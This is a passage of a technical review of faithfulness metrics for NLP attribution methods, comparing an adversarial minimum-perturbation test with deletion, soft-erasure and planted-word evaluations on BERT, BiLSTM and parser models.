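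The BERT results match only half of the prediction. The two length-based methods still lead the perturbation test, but scores within the other group differ widely. Comprehensiveness on film reviews ranges from 0.257 for gradient times input to 0.562 for LIME, although the two would give the same ranking in a linear model. Saturation may be lowering the score of gradient times input, as suggested earlier, and integrated gradients closes part of the gap, scoring 0.420.

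The correlation therefore depends on the model and on which methods are compared. Adding three more variants of gradient norm to the BiLSTM comparison would make the two criteria look even more opposed, though both tests would stay the same.

### The narrow lead of vanilla PGD

Vanilla PGD beats gradient norm on the perturbation test every time, but usually by very little.

| | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, vanilla PGD | BiLSTM, gradient norm | BiLSTM, vanilla PGD |
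|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.546 | 0.542 | 3.448 | 3.420 |
| Yelp | 1.034 | 1.022 | 9.438 | 8.943 |
| AGNews | 1.041 | 0.995 | 10.485 | 9.740 |

The improvement is at most 7%, and it is under 1% on film reviews for both models. Yin and colleagues used Student's t-test to compare their best method with each older one. For the BiLSTM, the lead over gradient norm was significant on Yelp and AGNews but not on film reviews.

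Vanilla PGD also had a small advantage over gradient norm, which has no setting to tune. Yin and colleagues chose vanilla PGD's radius from four values between 0.1 and 2.2 based on its performance on 50 development examples. Its lead of 0.004 for BERT on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

The 50 steps of PGD therefore add little to a single gradient, at least on this test. They help more in the "times input" version. For BERT on film reviews, switching from gradient times input to PGD times input improves the perturbation test score from 0.814 to 0.560 and comprehensiveness from 0.257 to 0.390. This also fits the saturation explanation, since the later steps of PGD can reach points where the gradient is larger. Yin and colleagues also rated the methods on stability, meaning whether the scores stay similar when words are replaced by synonyms, and vanilla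 PGD again came first.

### Different winners at different set sizes

All these scores are averages over several sizes of relevant set, which can hide changes in how the methods rank from one size to another. Yin and colleagues plotted the results for each size separately for BERT on Yelp, using one group of reviews with about 30 tokens and another with about 120. They removed or perturbed between 1 and 10 tokens in the shorter reviews and between 2 and 80 in the longer ones.

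Occlusion did best on both criteria when the sets of tokens were small. As the sets grew, integrated gradients gradually overtook it on comprehensiveness, and vanilla PGD overtook it on the perturbation test. Occlusion measures each token separately, so it is well suited to finding one or two powerful tokens, but it does not measure the combined effect of a larger group. Someone who wants an explanation to highlight three words might therefore choose occlusion, even though its average on the perturbation test ranks only fifth for this model on film reviews and fourth on Yelp.

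Yin and colleagues also selected one sentence to illustrate how deletion can misjudge a group of words. In that sentence, "not" and "hold" together make the sentiment negative. Judged by comprehensiveness, "hold" matters less than "will". They suggest that removing tokens breaks the interaction between "not" and "hold". Under the perturbation test, both words are important.

### Swapping out the top tokens

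A good test should react more when an important token leaves the relevant set than when a minor one does. To check this, Yin and colleagues took 50 film reviews, found the top four tokens in each, and replaced them one at a time with random tokens from elsewhere in the review. They began with the least important of the four. If M is the test's score and Sᵢ is the set after i replacements, the share of the total change reached by then is

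f(i) = |M(S₀) − M(Sᵢ)| / |M(S₀) − M(S₄)|

This rises from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues expected a good test to give a curve that bends upwards, because the later replacements remove more important tokens. Both curves rose, but the comprehensiveness curve was nearly straight, as if all four tokens mattered equally, while the perturbation test's curve bent upwards. They concluded that the perturbation test better preserves the order of importance.

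The design doesn't support this conclusion because the two tests used different relevant sets, taken from LIME for comprehensiveness and from vanilla PGD for the perturbation test. The four tokens that LIME picks might really be about equally important, while the four that vanilla PGD picks might differ more in importance. Running both tests on both kinds of set would have resolved this with little extra work.

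A more basic problem is also visible in the linear formula ε(S) = m / ‖w_S‖. Suppose the margin m is 2, each of the four relevant tokens has a gradient norm of 2, and each replacement has a gradient norm of 1. Suppose also that the four relevant tokens contribute equally to the logit, as do the replacements.

| Tokens replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε(S) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
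| f, perturbation test | 0 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 |
| f, fall in the logit after deletion | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The perturbation curve bends upwards even though the four tokens are equally important. This happens because the calculation divides by a square root, so each further loss from the set increases the required perturbation by more than the last. Deletion gives a straight line, which is correct here. An upward bend is therefore no evidence that the perturbation test detects differences in importance, and the published curves would look much the same if all the tokens in both kinds of set were equally important.

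*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* raises the related objection that the perturbation test and the deletion tests treat all tokens in the relevant set equally. The experiment by Yin and colleagues doesn't address this objection, because they changed which tokens were in the set but not the scores.

### Parsing ambiguous sentences

A parser gives a stricter test of how much each procedure disturbs the model, because it makes many linked decisions about one sentence. For every word, it chooses a "head", the word that the first word depends on. Yin and colleagues took 100 sentences with the same ambiguity as "I saw a cat with a telescope" from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English. They used the attribution methods to explain the parser's choice of head for the preposition.

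Vanilla PGD and gradient norm again did best on the perturbation test, scoring 3.358 and 3.373. The other methods scored between 4.315 and 5.257, and the random baseline scored 10.928. LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness, between 0.190 and 0.195, compared with 0.152 to 0.163 for the other methods and 0.051 for the random baseline. The rank correlation between the criteria is 0.64, or 0.50 without the random baseline. The parser, like the BiLSTM classifier, uses a one-layer recurrent network, so the negative correlations above are not a general property of such networks.

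For the parser, a rough check is also possible: whether an explanation ranks highly the nouns that resolve the ambiguity, such as "telescope". Gradient norm and vanilla PGD tended to rank these nouns highest. The same two methods score best on the perturbation test, which is some evidence in favour of that test, and one of the few pieces of evidence that doesn't rely on either perturbation or token removal.

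Yin and colleagues then compared the whole parse before and after each procedure. A similarity of 1 would mean that nothing had changed.

| Relevant set from | After removal | After perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.79 | 0.95 |

They conclude that the perturbation test is more suitable for parsing.

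Most of this gap probably follows from how the tests work. Deletion removed 10, 20 and 30% of the words, regardless of the effect. If similarity is the share of words that keep their head, and every removed word counts as changed, the average would be 0.80 even if the parse of the remaining words did not change. The observed values are 0.79 to 0.82.

The perturbation test, by contrast, is a search for the smallest change that flips a single decision. Sentences in this dataset average 23.5 words, so changing only one head would give a similarity of about 0.96. The observed values in the two columns, 0.95 and 0.96, are close to this estimate, which assumes a particular definition of similarity and sentences of average length.

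The result is still useful in practice because a perturbation that flips one head and leaves the others alone isolates the decision being explained, which deletion can't do. But the result doesn't show that deletion damages the parse of the remaining words. Comparing the parses over those words alone would test this, as would removing only as many words as needed to flip the preposition's head.

### Later use, and the lack of it on generative models

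These are results on small models from 2018 to 2022. The largest was the base version of BERT, with about 110 million parameters.

Searches in October 2026 found no published use of the minimum-norm test on a generative language model. They found only one later group that had run the test, Fel and colleagues, who used it on images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats their proof that, under certain assumptions, their method finds an optimal relevant set once the set is large enough. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes the test but expresses doubt that the altered inputs stay within the model's distribution. The most similar method for generative models is *Noiser* (2025), which adds bounded noise to the embeddings of large language models to produce attribution scores, not to evaluate them.

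Recent work on generative models mostly relies on deletion, with a variety of reference values:

- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets token embeddings to zero and records the probability of the correct next token, on models with up to 32 billion parameters.
- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens.
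- *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words of a question about an image with padding tokens, in up to 20 groups.
- *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences and checks whether the newly generated text still supports the original statement. It notes that comprehensiveness has a ceiling here, because a model can produce plausible text from memory without the removed sentences.

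One likely reason for the lack of perturbation tests is the compute they require, since the test needs many backward passes and a model with 32 billion parameters is nearly 300 times the size of BERT. Another likely reason is that a changed prediction is hard to define. If the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, an attack that changes the predicted next word from "big" to "large" counts as a success.

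The name "sensitivity" makes later work harder to trace, because several papers use it for how much an explanation changes, not how easily a prediction does. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), the term means the variation in attribution scores when random noise is added to the embeddings. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) even uses PGD, but to look for the largest change in the explanation within a fixed radius. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett attack the model and examine how the explanation changes.

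The problem that motivated the perturbation test persists in newer models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often altered news articles became less probable, as text, than 99% of the originals. For a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on the task, replacing the top-ranked tokens with a mask token made at most 1.5% of articles this improbable. For a version trained to follow instructions, it made 86 to 98% of them this improbable. Deleting the tokens instead had this effect on 12 to 60% of articles, depending on which attribution method had chosen the tokens.

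## What a low score does and does not show

A low ε(S) means that the attack found a small change to the embeddings in S that changes the model's prediction. It doesn't prove that the model relied on those tokens when it classified the original sentence. That conclusion assumes that models are most sensitive to the tokens they use, an assumption that can fail in several ways.

### Tokens that count against the prediction

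The model classified Yin and colleagues' sentence containing "hate" as positive. Deletion ranks "hate" low, while the perturbation test ranks it high. Whether the word belongs in the explanation depends on what the user wants to know. It is not a reason for the positive prediction, but a user asking which words the decision was sensitive to would probably want to see it.

Low scores are harder to interpret for neutral words. In "A very funny movie", the word "movie" is neither positive nor negative, but an attack could move its embedding towards that of "flop" and make the sentence negative. A low ε(S) for "movie" would then reflect what could stand in its place rather than what the word contributes.

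Hsieh and colleagues defend this behaviour for images, where they call such features "pertinent negatives". The black pixels to the left of a handwritten 1 support the prediction because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 4 or a 7. The defence is weaker for text, because a strongly negative word could appear in almost any position of a review. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that token scores can't express that a model chose a class because some feature was absent. The perturbation test partly measures such absences, but it can only attribute them to whichever token occupies the position.

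Deleting the word can separate these cases. If deleting "hate" raises the probability of the predicted class, the word counted against the prediction. If deleting "movie" changes nothing, its low ε(S) probably comes from a word that could replace it.

Yin and colleagues offer their other example as evidence that deletion underrates "hold" by breaking its interaction with "not". But if "not" affected the model only in combination with "hold", removing either word would cancel the whole effect, and deletion would rank both highly. Deletion can underrate "hold" only if "not" still makes the sentence look negative after "hold" is removed. The gap left by "hold" might cause this, or the model might treat "not" as a negative word in the full sentence too.

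The perturbation test has the advantage of avoiding the gap. But the claim that "hold" should matter is based on how a person reads the sentence, and models often ignore words that people need. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a document and then replaced the questions with empty text. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases.

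### Reliance without fragility

A model can depend on a token completely and still be insensitive to small changes in it. Suppose a classifier reads one number, u, from the embedding of "funny" and one number, v, from the embedding of the final period:

logit = g(u) + 10v

Here g(u) is −1 when u is zero or less, rises linearly to +1 at u = 1, and stays at +1 above that. "Funny" has u = 5, and words with similar meanings have u between 4 and 6, so the classifier treats them alike. Every token in the vocabulary has v = 0.

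| Token | Probability of "positive" after zeroing it (originally 0.73) | ε(S) for this token alone |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.27 | 4.5 |
| the period | 0.73 | 0.1 |

The prediction depends entirely on "funny", and zeroing the word flips it. But an attack needs a perturbation of about 4.5 to move u from 5 to just below 0.5, and PGD might not find it because the gradient of g is zero around u = 5.

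A model that has learned what "funny" means should give the same output for "hilarious" and "amusing", and developers sometimes train models to be stable when synonyms are swapped. As this training gets more effective, the words the model depends on score lower on the perturbation test.

Hsieh and colleagues could correctly reply that the test only compares relevant sets, so a large ε(S) for "funny" does no harm if every other token needs an even larger change. This may often keep the ranking correct in practice, but not when some unimportant token happens to be fragile, like the period in this example.

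### Fragility without reliance

The period contributes nothing to any prediction on real text, because v is zero for every token. Yet changing the period's embedding by 0.1 flips the class. Training would never correct the weight of 10, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to v and so is always zero. A real model's embeddings are unlikely to have exactly the same value in any coordinate, but they may hardly differ in some directions. Training has little influence on how the model responds to changes in those directions.

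An adversary can also create fragile tokens on purpose. Ju and colleagues describe a 2020 attack in which Wang and others attached a second network to an existing classifier. The second network gave uniform outputs, so it did not change the predictions, but it had large gradients for chosen tokens, such as the special token BERT places at the start of every input. Gradient-based attribution methods then ranked those tokens highly.

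The perturbation test might also give misleading results. If the second network's output keeps changing along its gradient for long enough to flip the class, ε(S) really is small for a token that plays no part in ordinary predictions. If the output soon levels off, ε(S) itself may be unaffected, but the misleading gradient could send PGD in the wrong direction and make the estimate too high. Ju and colleagues reply that users don't have to apply attribution methods without inspecting the model, and that such attacks fail once the user knows the model's structure. This helps against a crude addition like a second network, but not against fragile directions that arise by accident.

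Hsieh and colleagues raise a similar suspicion about SHAP, a rival method that had a better deletion score than their own Greedy-AS on ImageNet photographs (143.27 against 219.52, where lower is better). They suspected that SHAP was picking out "adversarial artifacts", features that are vulnerable to perturbation but not meaningful, partly because its explanations looked noisy. They concede that Greedy-AS also exploits the regions most susceptible to attack, but argue that these regions may still be meaningful, as their pictures show.

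That reply relies on how the explanations look to people, so it supports their plausibility more than their faithfulness. A better defence is that faithfulness doesn't require the features to be meaningful. If the model responds to a strange direction in the embeddings, a test of faithfulness should reveal this. This defence works for directions in which real words differ, because the model's response to them affects its predictions on real text, but it doesn't work for the period in the example above.

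### Perturbed embeddings usually match no word

Yin and colleagues explain the perturbation of "hate" as a change to a more negative verb. This makes the test easy to understand, but the attack rarely produces a verb or any other actual word.

Suppose the nearest word to "hate" in embedding space is at distance D. If the vector for "hate" moves by less than D/2, it is still closer to the original embedding of "hate" than to that of any other word. A score below D/2 therefore shows that the prediction can flip while the vector is still closest to "hate". The lower the score, the less the perturbation resembles replacing one word with another.

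The limit applies to each token separately, but the published norms cover the whole relevant set. For BERT on film reviews, the earlier estimates for gradient norm were 1.4 and 0.14. The reviews average 19 tokens, so the relevant sets average about six. If the perturbation were spread evenly over six tokens, each token would move by about 0.6 or 0.06 (the total divided by √6).

Yin and colleagues don't report the distances between embeddings, but anyone with the model can compute them from its embedding table. If a typical token's nearest neighbour were at distance 1, a move of 0.6 would take the token at most slightly more than halfway to it, and a move of 0.06 would leave the token almost where it started.

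Real words also give an upper limit on ε(S). If replacing "funny" with "dull" flips the prediction and the two embeddings are 1.3 apart, then ε(S) for "funny" is at most 1.3, because the attack is allowed to make that replacement. An estimate of 1.1 would suggest that the attack needed a change about as large as replacing the word. An estimate of 0.1 would mean that it flipped the prediction with a much smaller change, using a vector that no text can produce.

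### Is a small change a familiar one?

The main argument for the perturbation test is that small changes keep the input close to the model's training data. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* disputes this. Its evidence on deletion comes from a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which flagged 10% of ordinary test images and 64% of images with their top-scored pixels removed. Running a similar detector on perturbed embeddings would be more informative than arguing from the size of the perturbations.

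The size of a perturbation alone is poor evidence of how familiar the perturbed embedding is to the model, because familiarity also depends on direction. For example, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 10% dropout, which BERT normally also applies to its normalised embeddings. Dropout sets a random tenth of an embedding's numbers to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, which moves the embedding by about a third of its length. Many successful attacks may be tiny by comparison.

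Each embedding in BERT's base version has 768 numbers, so a random change is almost at right angles to any particular direction. Typically only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the change's length lies along the direction an attacker would choose. A random change a third as long as the embedding therefore moves it only about 1% of its length in that direction. Dropout exposes the model to random noise during training, but this does little to make it robust to an adversarial change of the same size.

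Even a change that preserves the meaning of a text can alter what a model relies on. Ju and colleagues showed this with a two-stage model for film reviews. The first stage selected 20% of the words, and the second stage received only those. The researchers then replaced up to 10% of the words in each review with close substitutes, searching for substitutions that kept the prediction the same but changed the selection the most. In 31.8% of the reviews, the new selection had no word in common with the old one, even when synonyms counted as identical. With up to 20% of the words replaced, this rose to 50.5%.

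This result comes from a worst-case search on an unusual model, whose stage for keeping or dropping each word may change its selection abruptly. Still, it weakens the inference from a flipped prediction. The model may reach the new class by using different evidence, in which case the perturbation reveals little about how it handled the original sentence. Deletion has the same problem and usually makes much larger changes, so this is no reason to prefer it. The perturbation test avoids sentences with gaps, but its inputs are still unfamiliar in a way that is harder to see.

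### Comparing scores across tokens and models

The perturbation test measures every change in the same absolute units, regardless of the embedding's length. A perturbation of 0.3 is large for an embedding of length 0.5 but small for one of length 5. Embedding length varies within a vocabulary, and in BERT common words tend to have shorter embeddings than rare ones.

Dividing the perturbation by the embedding's length can reverse a ranking. Take two tokens in a linear model with a margin of 2:

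| Token | Gradient norm | Embedding length | ε(S) | ε(S) divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Token A is more sensitive in absolute terms, but token B is more sensitive relative to the length of its embedding. The relative version depends on the gradient norm multiplied by the embedding length, which is the largest value that gradient times input could take. Using it therefore makes the test score explanations somewhat more like a deletion test does. Neither version is obviously right. Distance to the nearest word would also be a reasonable unit and would connect the scores to changes that can happen in text.

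Raw scores are even less comparable between models. On film reviews, the best attribution method for the recurrent network scored 3.420, about four times worse than random rankings did for BERT (0.853). The two models use different embeddings with different numbers of dimensions, and their decision boundaries lie at different distances from the inputs, so this gap doesn't mean that the recurrent network is harder to explain.

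Dividing by the random score removes much of the difference between the models. On film reviews, gradient norm's score was 0.64 times the random score for both BERT and the recurrent network. On news articles, the ratios still differed, at 0.58 for BERT and 0.76 for the recurrent network.

Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacked inputs to make it more robust, can also raise the scores. If no change shorter than r can flip a prediction, ε(S) is at least r for every relevant set, good or bad. Suppose a good ranking scores 0.4 and a random one 0.8 on an ordinary model, and the scores rise to 1.4 and 1.8 after adversarial training. The good ranking's score has more than tripled, and its ratio to the random score has risen from 0.50 to 0.78, but the explanations have not necessarily become worse.

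Another option is to divide ε(S) by the smallest adversarial perturbation of the whole sentence. This ratio is at least 1, and a value of 1 means that perturbing the relevant set alone is as effective as perturbing the full input. In a linear model, the ratio equals the length of the full weight vector divided by the length of its part for S, so the margin cancels out. It requires only one extra search per sentence and would be a sensible default for averaging over sentences, but it could not correct for differences in length between individual embeddings.

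### Does the test favour gradient methods?

Ju and colleagues argue that every test based on altering the input is an attribution method in disguise. If the evaluator deletes a single token and records how much the probability falls, the result is that token's occlusion score. The test then measures how closely other methods agree with occlusion. They call this a logic trap and show its effect with three attribution methods on film reviews:

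- Leave-one-out deletes the word.
- Marg averages over the words that BERT considers likely in its place.
- HEDGE replaces the surrounding words with padding tokens and measures how far the prediction is from the decision boundary.

| Alteration used in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace them with words sampled from BERT | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
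| Replace the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Higher scores are better in every row, and the best-scoring method is always the one that alters the input most like the evaluation does. An evaluator can therefore determine which method scores best by choosing how to alter the input.

The same criticism applies to the perturbation test. For a linear model, gradient norm is the test's exact solution, and in the published comparisons on text, it does better than every method that doesn't itself come from adversarial attacks. For this reason, Manna and Sett avoid gradient-based attacks and use ones that need only the model's outputs. They argue that gradient-based attacks could bias a comparison between methods that use gradients and methods that don't, such as LIME and SHAP, and that gradients can be manipulated.

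The evaluation may be biased towards gradient norm in two ways, and only the first has a technical remedy. PGD may find short perturbations more easily where gradients are large, even if equally short ones exist elsewhere. A gradient-free attack would remove that advantage. The second bias comes from the definition of ε(S), which favours tokens whose embeddings need only a small change to reach the decision boundary. Gradients estimate which tokens these are, so gradient norm would keep an advantage even with a perfect solver, in any model that is roughly linear near the input.

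Attacks that don't use gradients can also favour particular attribution methods. Manna and Sett's word-level attack chooses which words to replace by removing each one and measuring how the prediction changes, as occlusion does. LIME also works by removing words, although Manna and Sett consider their approach harmless because they believe modern attribution methods don't use such rough heuristics.

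Zhou and Shah argue that if a test uses only the model and the input, an attribution method can search directly for the ranking with the best score. They used beam search to maximize the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a RoBERTa film review classifier. Their method had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method, and took slightly less time (4.37 seconds against 4.75). Conversely, anyone can turn an attribution method into a test by measuring how far other explanations are from its own, and the method will by definition get the best score on that test.

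We learn almost nothing when a method wins a test it was built to optimise. We learn more from its performance on other tests, where Zhou and Shah's method did fairly well. It needed to remove 25.2% of tokens to flip a prediction, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Zhou and Shah also checked whether the method had exploited quirks of the model by adding random noise to the ranks. Its scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods, but they were still the best when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

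Greedy-AS is the equivalent for the perturbation test, and Hsieh and colleagues defend it the same way. They optimised ε(S) and still got good deletion scores, at least with random reference values. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS also had the best insertion score, 183.66 against 150.81 for the next best method. These results are evidence that minimising ε(S) finds more than quirks of the attack. However, Fel and colleagues got poor deletion results for Greedy-AS on handwritten digits, which counts against this.

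Yin and colleagues' PGD times input uses the same kind of attack as the perturbation test, yet it also improves on gradient times input under deletion, and not only on film reviews. For BERT on news articles, comprehensiveness was 0.205 with PGD times input and 0.081 with gradient times input, compared with 0.039 for random scores. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.275 with PGD times input and 0.240 with gradient times input.

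Neither reply fully answers the charge, because both concern attribution methods built from attacks, while the charge concerns the ranking of ordinary methods. Integrated gradients uses no attack, yet it had higher comprehensiveness than PGD times input for BERT on all three datasets. Vanilla PGD, which does best on the perturbation test, barely improved on gradient norm under deletion. The replies show that the perturbation test responds to something real in the model, but not that it ranks LIME and gradient norm correctly.

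### Checks a user can run

The easiest check is to compare each relevant set with random sets of the same size. For one sentence, the evaluator draws perhaps 20 random sets, estimates ε(S) for each, and reports how many score lower than the relevant set. This also avoids the problem of scale, since it uses only the order of the scores. Each random set needs its own search, so using 20 takes about 21 times as much computation, and the evaluator may have to limit the test to a small sample of sentences.

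Random sets can score better than sets chosen by an explanation method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* reports a program that a model had classified as vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. The same can happen in the perturbation test. In Hsieh and colleagues' ImageNet results, where lower is better, random rankings scored 56.11, ahead of leave-one-out (58.46) and SHAP (60.02). Random pixels are scattered over the whole photograph, so they probably always include some sensitive ones, while a badly chosen compact region may include none. In the published comparisons on text, however, random rankings always came last on ε(S).

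Planted words allow a stronger check because the evaluator knows in advance what the model must use. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, so the original text was unrelated to them. They inserted a word or short sentence that matched the label, such as "terrible" for one class and "excellent" for the other, and trained a model on the result. A model that predicts these labels accurately has to use the insertion.

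In the table below, precision is the share of planted words that a method ranks at the top. The last column shows how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every word of the planted sentence, as a share of the review's length (lower is better).

| Method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Precision, one word planted in both classes | Precision, one word planted in one class | Precision, sentence planted in both classes | Share of ranking needed for the sentence |
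|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

Gradient norm has the worst comprehensiveness of any real method, but it finds the whole planted sentence soonest. Deletion therefore seems to underrate it, which gives some support to its better rating on the perturbation test. With single planted words, however, LIME and occlusion have perfect precision, while gradient norm's is 0.51. That figure makes gradient norm look worse than it is, because the planted word was usually near the top of the ranking even when it wasn't first, and on average was within the top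 8%.

The results for sentences need caution because a model that sees "This is a great movie!" might use only "great". An explanation that highlighted only this word would be faithful but lose precision.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* plants a trigger without destroying the original task. For IMDB film reviews, the researchers added the trigger sentence "I have watched this movie last year." to the end of some training reviews to make the model misclassify them. They saved copies of the model during training and checked whether explanations focused more on the trigger as its influence grew. A second test added the trigger piece by piece, and a third followed ordinary training without a trigger. Each test gave a correlation between changes in the model and changes in the explanations.

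Integrated gradients had the best average correlation on IMDB, 0.82, and the plain gradient was not among the top six methods. The model was a bidirectional recurrent network, the same general kind on which integrated gradients had ranked worst of all the real methods in the perturbation test on film reviews. The evidence from planted text is therefore mixed.

An evaluator can check the perturbation test itself by training a model on reviews with planted words. The evaluator then estimates ε(S) for the planted word and for a random other word in each review, and counts how often the planted word has the lower value. A rate near 50% would mean that the test can't identify even a word that the model is known to use. A high rate would be encouraging, but only for simple shortcuts. As Zhou and Shah note, this kind of check covers only mechanisms that someone can induce by changing the data.

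Finally, the evaluator can add a second test of a different kind. Manna and Sett describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and argue that running several such tests is more practical than searching for a perfect one. If the second test is deletion, the cases where the two tests disagree are often more useful than those where they agree. If ε(S) is low but deletion has no effect, the prediction may be sensitive to small changes in the token even though the token contributes nothing, or a different word in that position might matter. Trying a few real replacements can distinguish these two possibilities. If deletion flips the prediction but ε(S) is high, the evaluator can repeat the deletion with other reference values. A flip under all of them suggests that the model relies on the token and is robust to small changes in it.

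## Soft erasure, bounded noise and word substitution

Deleting tokens makes a large but easily described change to the input, while the perturbation test makes a small change that usually corresponds to no text. Several groups have looked for methods between these two. Some blank out part of each embedding or add random noise to it, and others replace words with near-synonyms so that the input remains ordinary text.

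### Blanking part of an embedding

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras, introduced soft erasure because deletion leaves gaps in the sentence and treats all the tokens in the relevant set alike. Soft erasure alters every token in the input, changing those with higher importance scores more.

If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and aᵢ is its importance score, the altered embedding is

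xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where eᵢ ~ Bernoulli(q)

The mask eᵢ has as many entries as the embedding, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each mask entry is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so each number in the embedding is kept with probability q and otherwise set to zero. The evaluator sets q = 1 − aᵢ to remove what the explanation marks as important, and q = aᵢ to keep it.

Suppose "funny" has a score of 0.6 and the embedding (0.4, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3). To remove it softly, the evaluator keeps each number with probability 0.4. A typical mask is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), which gives (0, −0.2, 0, 0, −0.3). To keep it softly, the evaluator keeps each number with probability 0.6, and a mask of (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) gives (0.4, 0, 0.5, 0.1, 0). A token with a score of 0.1 would lose about a tenth of its numbers when softly removed and nine tenths when softly kept.

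The evaluator runs the model on both altered inputs and compares each fall in the predicted class's probability with the fall when the whole input is zero:

Soft-NC = fall after soft removal / fall with an all-zero input

Soft-NS = 1 − fall after soft keeping / fall with an all-zero input

NC and NS stand for normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency. Higher scores are better for both, and if the probability rises, the fall is counted as zero. For example, if the probability is 0.96 originally, 0.50 with an all-zero input, 0.70 after soft removal and 0.90 after soft keeping, then Soft-NC is (0.96 − 0.70)/(0.96 − 0.50) = 0.57 and Soft-NS is 1 − (0.96 − 0.90)/(0.96 − 0.50) = 0.87.

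These metrics use the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose how many tokens to remove. However, if the model already leans towards the predicted class when the input is all zeros, the denominator used for normalisation is close to zero and the metrics become extreme or undefined.

Soft erasure still uses zero as its reference value, and its changes can be large. On average, softly removing a token with score a moves its embedding by about √a times the embedding's length, which is 77% for a score of 0.6. Training with dropout may not make such inputs familiar to a model like BERT. Zhao and Aletras describe the procedure as a special case of dropout, but BERT's usual dropout rate of 10% matches only tokens with a score of about 0.1, and soft erasure doesn't rescale the remaining values as dropout does.

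### Diagnosticity near one half

Zhao and Aletras compared soft erasure with deletion on diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric scores a real attribution higher than a random one. They used five attribution methods and four datasets: film reviews (SST), medical abstracts (Evidence Inference), news articles (AG News) and reading comprehension (MultiRC).

| Metric | Average | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC |
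|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, normalised | 0.394 | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 |
| Soft-NC | 0.529 | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 |
| Sufficiency, normalised | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 |
| Soft-NS | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 |

The soft versions have higher averages, and the differences are statistically significant. But on average, Soft-NC scores only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance, and Soft-NS scores below it.

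Without ties, a diagnosticity of 0.394 would be more informative than 0.529, because an evaluator could reverse the verdict of normalised comprehensiveness and be right 60.6% of the time. But the metrics count every rise in probability as zero, so the real and random explanations tie when neither lowers the probability, and a tie counts as a failure. If 40% of comparisons were ties, a diagnosticity of 0.394 would mean that the real explanation won 39.4% of all comparisons and lost only 20.6%. An evaluator can't tell from the averages alone whether a metric tends to score random explanations higher or often produces ties.

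Zhao and Aletras suggest another reason for the low values under deletion. For an abstract about the blood pressure drug aliskiren, normalised comprehensiveness was 0.813 for DeepLIFT and 0.853 for random scores. DeepLIFT's top 20% of tokens included many repeats of "aliskiren", "from" and "in". The random tokens were more varied, so removing them may have taken away more information.

Results for individual attribution methods raise a further doubt about soft erasure. Soft-NC's diagnosticity was between 0.640 and 0.658 for all five methods on AG News, and between 0.397 and 0.415 on MultiRC. These methods often identify different tokens as important, so the values would likely differ more if Soft-NC measured the quality of each explanation. It may instead measure something the real methods share, such as how their scores are spread between 0 and 1.

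*Gender Bias in Explainability* applied both soft metrics to four BERT-based models and GPT-2. It describes the metrics as proven more accurate than deletion, but the diagnosticity results are too weak to support that claim.

Zhao and Aletras also tried adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings in proportion to the importance scores. This was closer to the perturbation test, but the noise was random rather than adversarial. It did worse than blanking in early experiments, although they tried seven variances from 0.005 to 2. They suspect the method is too sensitive to the noise level. Scaling the model's attention to each token by its importance score also did worse.

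### What counts as a change in generated text

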